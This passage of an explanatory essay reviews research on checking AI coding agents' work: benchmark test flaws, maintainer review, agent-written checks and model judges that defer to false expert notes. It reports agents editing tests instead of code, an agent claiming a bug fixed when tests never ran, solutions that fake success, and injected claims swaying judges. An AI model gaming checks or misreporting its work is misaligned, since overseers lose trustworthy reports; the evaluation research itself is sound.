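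OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that the company may have had a strategic reason to criticise the older one. But anyone can inspect the published examples and confirm that Pylint's tests import a function the task never names. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set and estimates that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. One person's audit is weak evidence for the exact figure, and "unsolvable" is a narrower label than "broken".

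Adding tests to catch more faulty patches can also cause correct patches to be rejected. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers checked all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to how the reference patch happened to behave. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. How many of those 2,184 are really faulty depends on how well the revision worked.

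### What maintainers would merge

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured in March 2026 how often a project's maintainers would reject a patch that passes the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by agents using five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

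Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or about 33% after the correction. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

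The correction treats the rejection of human fixes as noise that affects every good patch equally, and it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the true share of good patches is lower than the adjusted score. Some disagreement among reviewers is normal. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

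METR asked the maintainers to give a main reason for each rejection. They said that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because the code was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

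The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

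The tasks were small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. A merged result from several agents would usually be much larger and give reviewers more to object to. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate from one model to the next, but METR calls this only weak evidence because the result depends on the choice of models.

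METR found few false rejects. It showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and they accepted a patch for only one of those issues. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some correct solution, in tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. METR looked at whether particular rejected patches were good, and its 31 patches were not a random sample either.

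### Which gaps matter for the goal

These studies describe three separate gaps between passing the tests and finishing the task.

Untested behaviour bears most directly on whether the goal has been met. If the shop's download leaves out refunded orders or the change breaks invoices, the owner doesn't have what she asked for, even if the tests pass. Two of the reasons METR's maintainers gave, that a patch did not fix the issue or that it broke other code, concern untested behaviour. Many of PatchDiff's undecided cases would need an answer from the person who made the request. For example, more testing can't settle whether a reloaded figure should keep its canvas, because that depends on what users want.

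Tests stricter than the request can reject correct work. The agent may have met the goal and still use its remaining attempts to guess a name or an extra space that the tests require. The best protection is to test through the part of the product that the user interacts with. Pylint's test could have accepted any function name by running the diagram tool and looking for the type in its output. If another program depends on a particular name or format, the request should specify it.

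Code quality is part of the task only if the request includes it, explicitly or by custom. Maintainers of an open-source project ask for a change they can merge, so quality is part of that task. The shop owner gets the download she asked for even if the code behind it is clumsy, though that code may be harder to change later. Automatic style checkers can enforce some conventions, but METR's maintainers also made judgments that would be hard to write as a test.

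No study so far has measured how large these gaps are for current agents. PatchDiff's patches come from late-2024 systems, and OpenAI's audits examined the tasks but did not measure how often particular agents receive a wrong verdict. A better study would draw tasks at random from projects whose fixes were not public when the models were trained. Two people who know each project would judge every result, including those that failed the tests, without seeing the test verdict. They would say separately whether the result does what was requested and whether they would merge it. If the request left something unspecified, the researchers would ask the person who wrote it.

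The agents should work both with and without access to the test results, because a stopping check gives them feedback, unlike SWE-bench. They should also get at least one chance to respond to a review. If about 11% of passing results are wrong, reviewers would have to judge roughly 420 passing results to measure that share to within three percentage points. Measuring false rejects requires a similar effort on failing results, and METR's 31 patches are only a start.

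## What checks written by the agents themselves prove

Unlike the bugs in SWE-bench, the shop's download button has no developer-written test, so the third agent has to write one. That agent then has to decide what the request leaves open, such as whether the file should include cancelled orders. The test runs as a program, but it checks the product against a model's interpretation of the request.

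Relying on executable checks is therefore closer to relying on model judgment than it looks. Advocates of executable checks would replace a weak check with a better one, but for a new task a model will often write the better one too. Both a model judge and an agent that writes a test interpret the goal, the judge when it gives its verdict and the agent when it picks the expected values. Putting the interpretation into a test lets the owner inspect it and applies it to every attempt in the same way, but any mistake in it also applies to every attempt.

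The mistake does most harm when it also shapes the code. If an agent wrongly leaves cancelled orders out of the download, its own test will expect them to be missing. In the earlier example, 60% of results are correct, and a check that accepts 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones leaves about 97% of accepted results correct. Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong results come from a misreading that the test shares. The check accepts all of those and 5% of the other wrong results, so b, the share of wrong results it accepts, rises from 0.05 to about 0.29, and only about 83% of accepted results are correct. The quarter is an assumption, but even a modest overlap between the errors in the code and the errors in the test makes passing the test much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

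### Writing a check that accepts every valid solution

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write acceptance checks. An agent received the instruction and environment it would normally get to solve a task, but instead had to write a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. The benchmark then ran that program on solutions the agent had never seen.

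The benchmark has 222 tasks drawn from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tool-call tasks, the check tests whether a solution calls the right functions with the right arguments. In 80 state tasks, it evaluates what a solution did in an environment, such as a store's order system. In the other 47, which are code tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it evaluates a patch.

Of the 4,993 hidden cases, 1,566 are valid. These include a reference solution for each task and variants that differ in format or reach the goal by another permitted route. The other 3,427 are invalid and include unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, which exploit a gap in the checking or fake a sign of success. The researchers began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original benchmarks' scoring was faulty. They dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test log counted skipped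 tests as passes.

The score is the percentage of valid solutions that a check accepts plus the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects, minus 100. Both percentages are averages over tasks. A check that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect check scores 100. If a check always returns a verdict, the score equals 100 × (a − b) in the notation used earlier.

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same harness, Pi. The table shows the top four and two others. Each figure is rounded separately.

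| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. If 60% of an agent's results were correct, about 95% of the results accepted by a check with GPT-6 Astra's rates would be correct, but the check would also reject a third of the correct results. That 95% is probably too high for an agent that checks its own work. The researchers constructed the invalid solutions, so the benchmark has no case in which one agent's misreading of the task produced both the solution and the check.

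The difficulty depended on the type of task. Averaged over the models, checks accepted 79% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks, 40% on code tasks and 28% on state tasks. No model's checks accepted half of the valid solutions on state tasks. The best models did much better on code, where Kimi K3's checks accepted 79.5% of the valid patches and rejected 97.5% of the invalid ones.

Most false rejects came from checks that accepted nothing. In the records of nine models, checks that returned FAIL on every case of their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejects. In one configuration from a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 123 of the 222 checks accepted every valid solution, 76 accepted none and 23 accepted some. Testing each check on one correct solution would therefore have exposed at least 76 of the 99 checks that rejected a valid solution.

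If a check rejects everything, the person running a team of agents can at least see the failure, because no attempt passes and the budget runs out. A check that rejects correct work does more damage if the agent keeps changing the work until it passes.

The scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of the 36 combinations tested, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. Reasoning settings also varied between harnesses, and each combination produced its checks only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

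### A permitted query that the check forbids

One of the state tasks requires the agent to submit a bank customer's credit-card application and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote the check for this task. To catch solutions that make unrelated changes, the model made the check reject any solution that uses a tool outside a list of allowed tools.

The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes. The task's public tool list includes this query, which only reads data, so a valid solution may use it.

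The agent tried its check on a solution that it expected to pass. That solution did not look up past disputes, so it could not expose the gap in the list. It still failed, because the agent had used up its allowance for running the environment and the check could no longer replay the solution. The agent acknowledged that this test was incomplete and delivered the check anyway.

All nine hidden valid solutions used the query. The check labelled it an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected the solutions without running them. A larger allowance would probably not have helped, because the agent's test solution would have passed but the list would still have been wrong.

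Yin and colleagues found that 16 checks rejected valid solutions because they enforced conditions that the task did not impose. Eight of the 16, including the bank check, rejected every solution that the agent expected to pass. One check for a store task had to count three office items, but its keyword list lacked "headphones", so it found only two and rejected every valid solution.

In the other eight, the agent's tests passed only because they used solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For a Django bug, one check rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The agent's test patch edited a different file and passed, but all four valid hidden patches edited an `__init__.py` file and failed. A second agent, using the same model in another harness, wrote a check that confirmed the test files were unchanged and then ran the patched code. This check accepted all four valid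 patches and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

The researchers selected these 16 checks to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split does not show how common each fault is.

Running out of executions was a wider problem. The agents had 20 executions per task for exploring the environment and testing their checks. With GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness, a higher reasoning setting raised the number of tasks on which the agent used all 20 from 4 to 77, out of 127 state and code tasks. On 30 of the 32 tasks from the benchmark that includes the bank, the agent ran out before it had written a first version of the check. The higher setting improved the overall score by only half a point. An agent that has to write a check should save some executions for testing the finished version.

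### Whether writing tests helps agents solve tasks

Agents also write tests while they work, to check whether a change does what they expect. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted the 500 tasks in a simple harness that let them decide whether to write tests.

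| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote almost no test files and solved nearly as many tasks as the top model. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether tests help, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any.

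GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks both with and without the request for tests, although 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and another 27 from solved to unsolved. Gemini solved 5 fewer with the request. Kimi solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer when told not to write tests. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Without new test files, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens per task and DeepSeek 33% fewer.

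However, the results do not show that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of six points would matter. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, whereas a new feature such as the shop's download would have none. Each instruction was tried once per task, and some of the original runs used an older version of the harness. The agents also used their tests only as an aid while working, not to decide whether they could stop, so the experiment is weak evidence about using agent-written tests as a gate.

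All five models that wrote enough test files to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions, which are statements that fail if a condition is false. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and 5 assertions. A print statement cannot fail just because the value is wrong. The agent has to read the value and decide whether it looks right, so many of these files depend on a model's judgment even though the agent ran them as programs. Recording only their exit codes would give a harness little information.

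*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests to open-source projects with 24,941 from people's. A program classified the Python code without running it. It rated 85% of the agents' assertions and 88% of the people's as strong, meaning that they checked something specific, such as an exact value. The agents' tests used a wider range of unusual inputs, such as zero or an empty list. They also contained more patterns that can make a test unreliable, such as random numbers and file access, with 0.41 per file compared with 0.30 in people's tests.

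The comparison is too weak to show who writes better tests. The program did not recognise the plain `assert` statement used in pytest, a popular Python testing tool, and found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison. They also report patterns that can make tests unreliable, but no measured rate of unreliable tests.

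Their program shows why a check needs to be tested on an example whose answer is known. It found no negative inputs in either group, which is hard to believe of 200,000 files. Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, but the program looked for a single constant, so it probably could not detect negative inputs. Running it on one file known to contain −1 would have revealed this.

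### Ten tests from one requirement

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses agent-written tests to decide when to stop. It first expands a bug report into a structured requirement that includes steps to reproduce the fault, the expected behaviour and a way to confirm the fix. An agent then writes a patch from the requirement and, separately, ten test scripts. Each script checks that the fault is gone and that existing behaviour still works.

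The system accepts a patch early only if it passes all ten scripts. Otherwise another agent looks for a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirement, and the system revises the requirement and the tests before trying again. After four rounds it submits the patch that passed the largest share of its scripts.

The extra detail can help an agent write a correct patch. On a Django issue about compressed files, an agent working from the original report wrongly assumed that the encoding of a file ending in ".Z" is called "Z". REAgent's requirement gave the correct file type, and REAgent's patch was correct.

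On 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, REAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46%, while the best competing systems solved 35%. Averaged over three benchmarks, it solved 25.7% with one round and about 36% with ten, so repeated feedback probably helped. These figures measure the whole system, including the improved requirement, and don't show how many of the test scripts were correct. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that some scripts contain errors and rely on them as a group.

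When all ten scripts must pass, one faulty script can reject a correct patch. If a correct patch had a 95% chance of passing each script and the errors were independent, it would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the patch and every script come from the same requirement. If that requirement leaves out cancelled orders, ten passing scripts may be little better evidence than one.

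### Stopping when the agent's own checks pass

An agent can also stop too soon because its tests, though correct, cover too little. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied agents that build whole programs. In most of their experiments, the agent had to rewrite a program from scratch, given its documentation and a working copy (the reference program). The agent could run the reference program on any input and compare the results with those of its own program, but it could not see the tests that would score its work.

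The researchers read all 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped immediately after one of its own checks passed, while many hidden tests were still failing. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, the agent merged each program's error messages into its normal output before comparing the programs' output, which would hide a message that went to the wrong place.

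On atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. With subagents it reached 77%. When the researchers told the single agent to try every command and option of the reference program before writing any code, and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing, it reached 75%. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 percentage points.

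Atlas was an unusually favourable case. Across the hard tasks, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 6.7 points on average but by only 1.3 at the median, so most of the gain came from a few tasks. The instruction increased the cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The instruction made little difference for GPT-6 Sol, and for GPT-6.1 Sol the average score fell by 1.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, so it may have had less to gain.

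The reference program seems to have been important. On four hard tasks that provided a written specification but no reference program, an agent told to check every example in the specification scored lower than the agent without that instruction. Four tasks is a small sample, and repeated runs of the same set-up often differ by several points. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that more checking helps when the agent can compare its work with something it did not write.

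The agents' own checks also missed damage done after the parts were combined. In longer runs, Lyu and colleagues told agents to keep working past every stop until a time budget ran out. In one task, a main agent used up to 20 subagents and had to rebuild solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. It added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a form that every import line has. The main agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, so none could expose the fault.

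By the end of that run, 138 hidden tests that had once passed were failing, and all of them broke while only the main agent was editing. For 137 of these, a broad re-check at the time found no difference from the reference program. Another 296 tests passed for a single agent but never passed in this run, so the 138 broken tests explain only part of its low score.

The same thing happened in other runs. In the runs with subagents, the researchers traced each of 15 breaks to an edit in code that every input passes through. After 14 of those edits, the agent ran its own tests, but no test used an input that the edited code now rejected. Single agents made the same kind of mistake, so subagents are not its only cause. Lyu and colleagues recommend checking the integrated result with new inputs rather than stored ones.

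### What makes an agent-written check informative

A new test should fail on the version from before the change, as the acceptance gate described earlier requires. This is not enough on its own, because a check that rejects everything would also fail on that version. The bank check would have met this requirement.

The check should therefore also pass a solution that is known to be correct. For a bug that somebody has already fixed, the old fix can be that solution. The shop has never had a download button, but the owner or her accountant could prepare by hand the file that one test customer should receive, including a cancelled order and a refund. The agent can run the part of its check that inspects the file on this example before any code exists, but it can't run the part that clicks the button until the button is built. If the check cannot run on the example, it remains untested.

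A correct example shows that the check accepts one solution, but the check must also accept the other solutions that the request allows. If the owner did not specify the order of the columns, swapping two of them should not cause a failure. An agent can find such variations by asking which line of the request or which project rule requires each condition in its check. In the bank task, no rule prohibited looking up past disputes, so the check should not have prohibited it either. The agent should also break one real requirement at a time, for example by deleting the cancelled order from the correct file, and confirm that the check fails.

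The expected values in a check need a source other than the author's own reading of the request. Sometimes a document provides them. One check in VerifierBench treated a missing argument as an empty string, although the tool's description stated the default value. A reference program can provide them for a rebuilt tool, and the shop's orders table can confirm the rows and amounts in the download. A separate agent that writes tests from the request without seeing the code will not copy the code's mistakes, but if it uses the same model it may misread the request in the same way. Only the shop's owner can say whether she wants cancelled orders included, and answering that question before the work starts is less trouble for her than getting a wrong file.

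Agents sometimes change the tests instead of the code, so graders keep the test files where the agents cannot edit them. For an agent-written check, the same protection means trying it on the examples and then locking it before work on the product begins.

Yin and colleagues recommend testing the final version of a check on permitted variations and on a violation of each requirement, but they did not measure whether this advice improves the checks. Researchers could also measure how often a solution and its check share a mistake. They could have one agent write both for each VerifierBench task, use the benchmark's own scoring program to find the wrong solutions, and count how many the agent's check accepts. They could then run the same check on wrong solutions from other models. If it accepts more of the agent's own errors than of theirs, the difference would estimate how much weaker a pass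 is as evidence when the agent writes its own check.

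## How reliable a model's verdict is

A model judge, unlike a check that an agent wrote in advance, has to interpret the goal and the evidence each time it gives a verdict. It can therefore make mistakes that a program can't, such as overlooking a detail in a screenshot or changing its verdict because of an irrelevant remark.

### A coded verifier against a model judge

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares executable checks with model judgment on ordinary desktop work. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks, such as adding commission formulas to a spreadsheet, in 33 applications that the agent operates through the screen. A coded verifier then reads the application's files, databases and settings, and scores the result against a checklist of about seven items.

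The researchers gave 120 completed runs to human annotators, the verifier and a model judge. The verifier agreed with the annotators on 113 tasks (94%) and the judge on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the verifier agreed on 97.3% and the judge on 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

The judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined their screenshots. It could ask for more screenshots but couldn't open a file or query the application. In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both into one. The screenshot looked nearly right, but the workbook showed what each cell contained. In another task, the decisive evidence was an error line in a terminal and a missing output file, but a screenshot shows only the visible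 part of the terminal.

The comparison is therefore partly between two kinds of evidence. A judge that could open the workbook would probably have noticed the empty cell.

Models also contribute to the verifier's accuracy. An AI agent wrote the verifier, tested it against the real applications, and then refined it using a model judge's objections. The verifier and the judge disagreed at least once in 159 of 450 practice runs. Wei and colleagues attributed 76 of these cases to faults in the verifier, and the procedure repaired 68 of them. In one run, an agent met all ten requirements of a task to tag and rate three photos in a program called darktable. The verifier marked four requirements as failed because it looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stores them. The judge had seen the tags on the screen and passed all ten.

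These repairs raised the verifier's agreement with the annotators from 85.2% to 94.1% on the same 120 tasks, and widened its lead over the judge from about 6 percentage points to 15. The 94.1% may be slightly too high, because the researchers also applied the repair procedure to some finished tasks, which may have included some of the 120.

The result does not carry over to goals that are hard to code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with at least one requirement that a program couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. A judge looking at the picture may do better on those tasks, but they aren't part of the comparison. The researchers also selected tasks whose outcomes a program could inspect, so 17 in about a thousand doesn't show how often real goals are hard to code. Checking the rows and amounts in the shop's download resembles the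 tasks they kept, while judging whether the accountant finds the file easy to use is closer to the ones they excluded.

### When the record leaves out the evidence

A transcript judge may see only a summary of what the helpers did. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much the missing detail matters, using about 2,200 items from four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover whether a particular step was correct, whether a run was safe, which of two runs was better, and how an agent behaved in an interactive environment. None of them tests exactly whether a task is finished.

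Seven models judged each run from its full record and from three versions that each hid part of it. One version folded several steps into a single action. Another presented them as the work of a second agent and showed only the result it returned. The third replaced the early history with a short marker. The researchers then restored the hidden steps and asked the models to judge again.

Among verdicts that had been correct with the full record, folding the steps lost 31.0%, delegating them lost 30.9%, and shortening the history lost 20.3%. A verdict counted as lost if it became wrong or if the judge no longer gave a usable one. Putting the hidden steps back recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived.

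In a smaller experiment with two of the models, repeating the question with the same reduced record recovered between 23% and 33% of the lost verdicts, so some losses evidently came from unstable verdicts rather than missing evidence. Adding the names of the hidden tools and actions, without their inputs or outputs, recovered 34–54%, and adding the exact record recovered 74–83%. A helper's statement that it ran the tests is therefore a poor substitute for the printed results.

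The judge's method affected the kind of failure. The table shows what happened to correct verdicts when the record combined several steps into one.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Became wrong | Gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Listed its evidence first | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Listed its evidence, then audited its own answer | 9.4% | 39.9% |

For a stopping check, a missing verdict is usually less harmful than a wrong one. If a judge gives no verdict on the shop's download because it has seen only a summary, the harness can fetch the file and ask again, whereas a wrong "met" ends the work before the task is done. But a judge that gives no verdict on two-fifths of the cases it could otherwise decide correctly would cause a lot of delay, unless the harness can supply the missing information.

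### When the judge misreads the evidence

A judge can also have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Gao gave models the recorded results of repository tests and asked them to report the facts and reach a verdict. In one condition, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to decide.

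Another experiment by Gao used 16 tests and two models, and varied whether the models received the complete test record and whether they saw the original bug report, for a total of 128 outputs. The models gave a verdict in 122 of them, all correct. But only 95 of those outputs also reported the facts correctly and claimed no more than the evidence supported. Sixteen misreported a fact, and 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the test had shown. In the shop, a model that made the second kind of error might correctly say that the server test passed and then add that customers can download their orders, although nobody has pressed the button.

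These errors matter even when the verdict is right. In a loop like `/goal`, a false fact in the judge's reason can send the agent to repair something that works. Claiming more than the evidence supports is worse for a stopping check, because its purpose is to decide whether the results of particular tests are enough to call the task done.

Working agents make the same kind of mistake about their own tests. In one Django repair, the agent edited a function that the test runner calls before running any tests, and the edit used a name that the agent had not imported. Neither of the two requested test suites could start, but the agent reported the bug as fixed. In three other attempts at the same bug, a different model also stopped the tests from starting, but it didn't claim success. These experiments used a few small models and at most a couple of dozen tests each, so they show that the errors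 happen but not how common they are among the strongest models.

### When an expert has supposedly already checked

A tool-using judge can gather its own evidence, which should protect it from gaps in a summary. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge also resists a false opinion. The judges had the full record of an agent's run and tools to run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The runs came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and three datasets in AJ-Bench, a benchmark built for tool-using judges. The AJ-Bench datasets cover file tasks, database tasks and web research. A fixed check determined the true outcome of every run.

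Each of four models judged every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. The main measure was the share of correct verdicts that this false claim overturned.

Even without the note, judges with tools were right on only 55% to 83% of runs in the AJ-Bench datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 83% on file tasks, 74% on database tasks and 72% on web research. It misjudged about a quarter of the database runs even though it could query the finished database.

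The table combines all five datasets. The last column shows the accuracy that remains if the note contradicts every correct verdict and never corrects a wrong one.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy after the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
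| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

Brown and colleagues report that up to 40% of correct verdicts were overturned, which is close to the figure for the worst judge. Across individual combinations of judge and dataset, the share ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. A much weaker note, in which someone admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned 11% on average, though part of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

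### Three ways of giving in

The researchers compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note, and sorted the failures into three types.

In over-trust, the judge collects the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion, then abandons it. One agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. A judge that had received a false note confirmed that all 200 were there, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run.

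Under-investigation means that the judge stops looking too early. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created its own table with 12 rows of invented people. When the judge had no note about the work, it counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note said that the work was complete, the judge looked only at the 12-row table and gave a score of 95.

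A judge hallucinates when it makes up a reason for its verdict. In one run, an agent sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, but failed the run because it assumed a grader would look in a different directory.

A panel of three models sorted the overturned verdicts by type of failure. It attributed 75% of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust, while the two open-weight judges' failures were more evenly spread. Three people also labeled 97 of the overturned verdicts without seeing the panel's answers. By majority, they classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The panel agreed with them on 74% of cases but labeled nearly three times as many as hallucinations, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

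Taking more turns did not clearly make the judges less likely to give in. On runs where they took more turns, the two Claude judges gave in more often and the open-weight judges less often. The researchers didn't control the number of turns, and difficult cases may both take longer and lead to verdicts that are easier to overturn.

### Which false notes would matter to a stopping check

A false note that the work has failed leads to needless rework, while a false note that it has succeeded can produce a false accept. On four of the five datasets, the judges resisted false claims of success better. On database tasks, for example, notes claiming failure overturned 61% of the correct verdicts they opposed, and notes claiming success overturned 34%. On Terminal-Bench the figures were 28% and 5%. Only SWE-bench Verified showed the opposite, with 21% for claims of failure and 36% for claims of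 success.

A judge is most likely to meet a false claim of success in the record of the agent's work, written by the agent itself. Further experiments with Sonnet suggest that such a claim would influence the judge less than the expert's note did, though every source tested had a large effect. The judge had to mark which types of error a failed run contained, and was told in the note that it contained all of them. When the note was in the judge's instructions, the judge marked 77% of the error types it had previously left unmarked. When the same words appeared as a message from the agent, it marked 43%. In a separate comparison of sources, it marked 80% when the claim was attributed to a human expert and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier model judge.

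Brown and colleagues also suggest that judges are less likely to reverse their verdicts where they can run tests. Across the four judges, the note overturned about 22% of correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified and about 30% on the other datasets. But the difference varied by judge. On SWE-bench, Sonnet reversed only 3% of verdicts and Qwen 12%, while Opus reversed 37%, about the same as elsewhere, and GPT-OSS 36%, more than elsewhere. Sonnet had also produced the SWE-bench runs, so it may have favoured its own work. The researchers did not measure how easy each dataset was to verify, and the results are weak evidence that runnable tests keep judges from reversing their verdicts.

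SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of these judges for another reason. By a rough calculation from the published rates, more than 90% of their correct verdicts there were on successful runs. A judge that accepted every run would therefore have been right about 70% of the time or more. These judges scored between 71% and 79%, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they can recognise a failed repair, which they must do to avoid false accepts.

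### Attempts to reduce deference

The researchers tried four safeguards with Sonnet. The table shows how often the false note still overturned a correct verdict and how often a note corrected a wrong one.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to rely on earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Rules drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
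| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits rejections | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues object that the most effective safeguards also remove useful corrections. In one web research task, a live page the judge needed was blocked. The judge without a note assumed the agent's claim was true, while the judge that had been told the work was incomplete found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false. The panel attributed about a third of the corrections to better investigation of this kind.

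The objection is weaker than the percentages suggest, because Sonnet was right about 75 times out of 100. Cutting the overturned share of those correct verdicts from 18% to 5% preserves about ten of them, while cutting the corrected share of the other 25 from 30% to 12% loses four or five corrections. The one-line instruction is therefore worth including, although the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, and it may work less well against an unexpected one. A harness can also avoid part of the problem by not passing earlier verdicts to the judge, but it can't withhold the agent's own claims if the judge has to read the transcript.

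### Stronger models, more tools, better prompts

Defenders of model judgment can reply that better models will not share these faults. Sheshanarayana and Goli's results partly support this. When the judges answered directly and the record hid some steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, lost at most about half as many correct verdicts as Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the four benchmarks, and about the same number on the other. Deference doesn't follow the same pattern, since Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without the false note and the least accurate with it. Four judges are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra.

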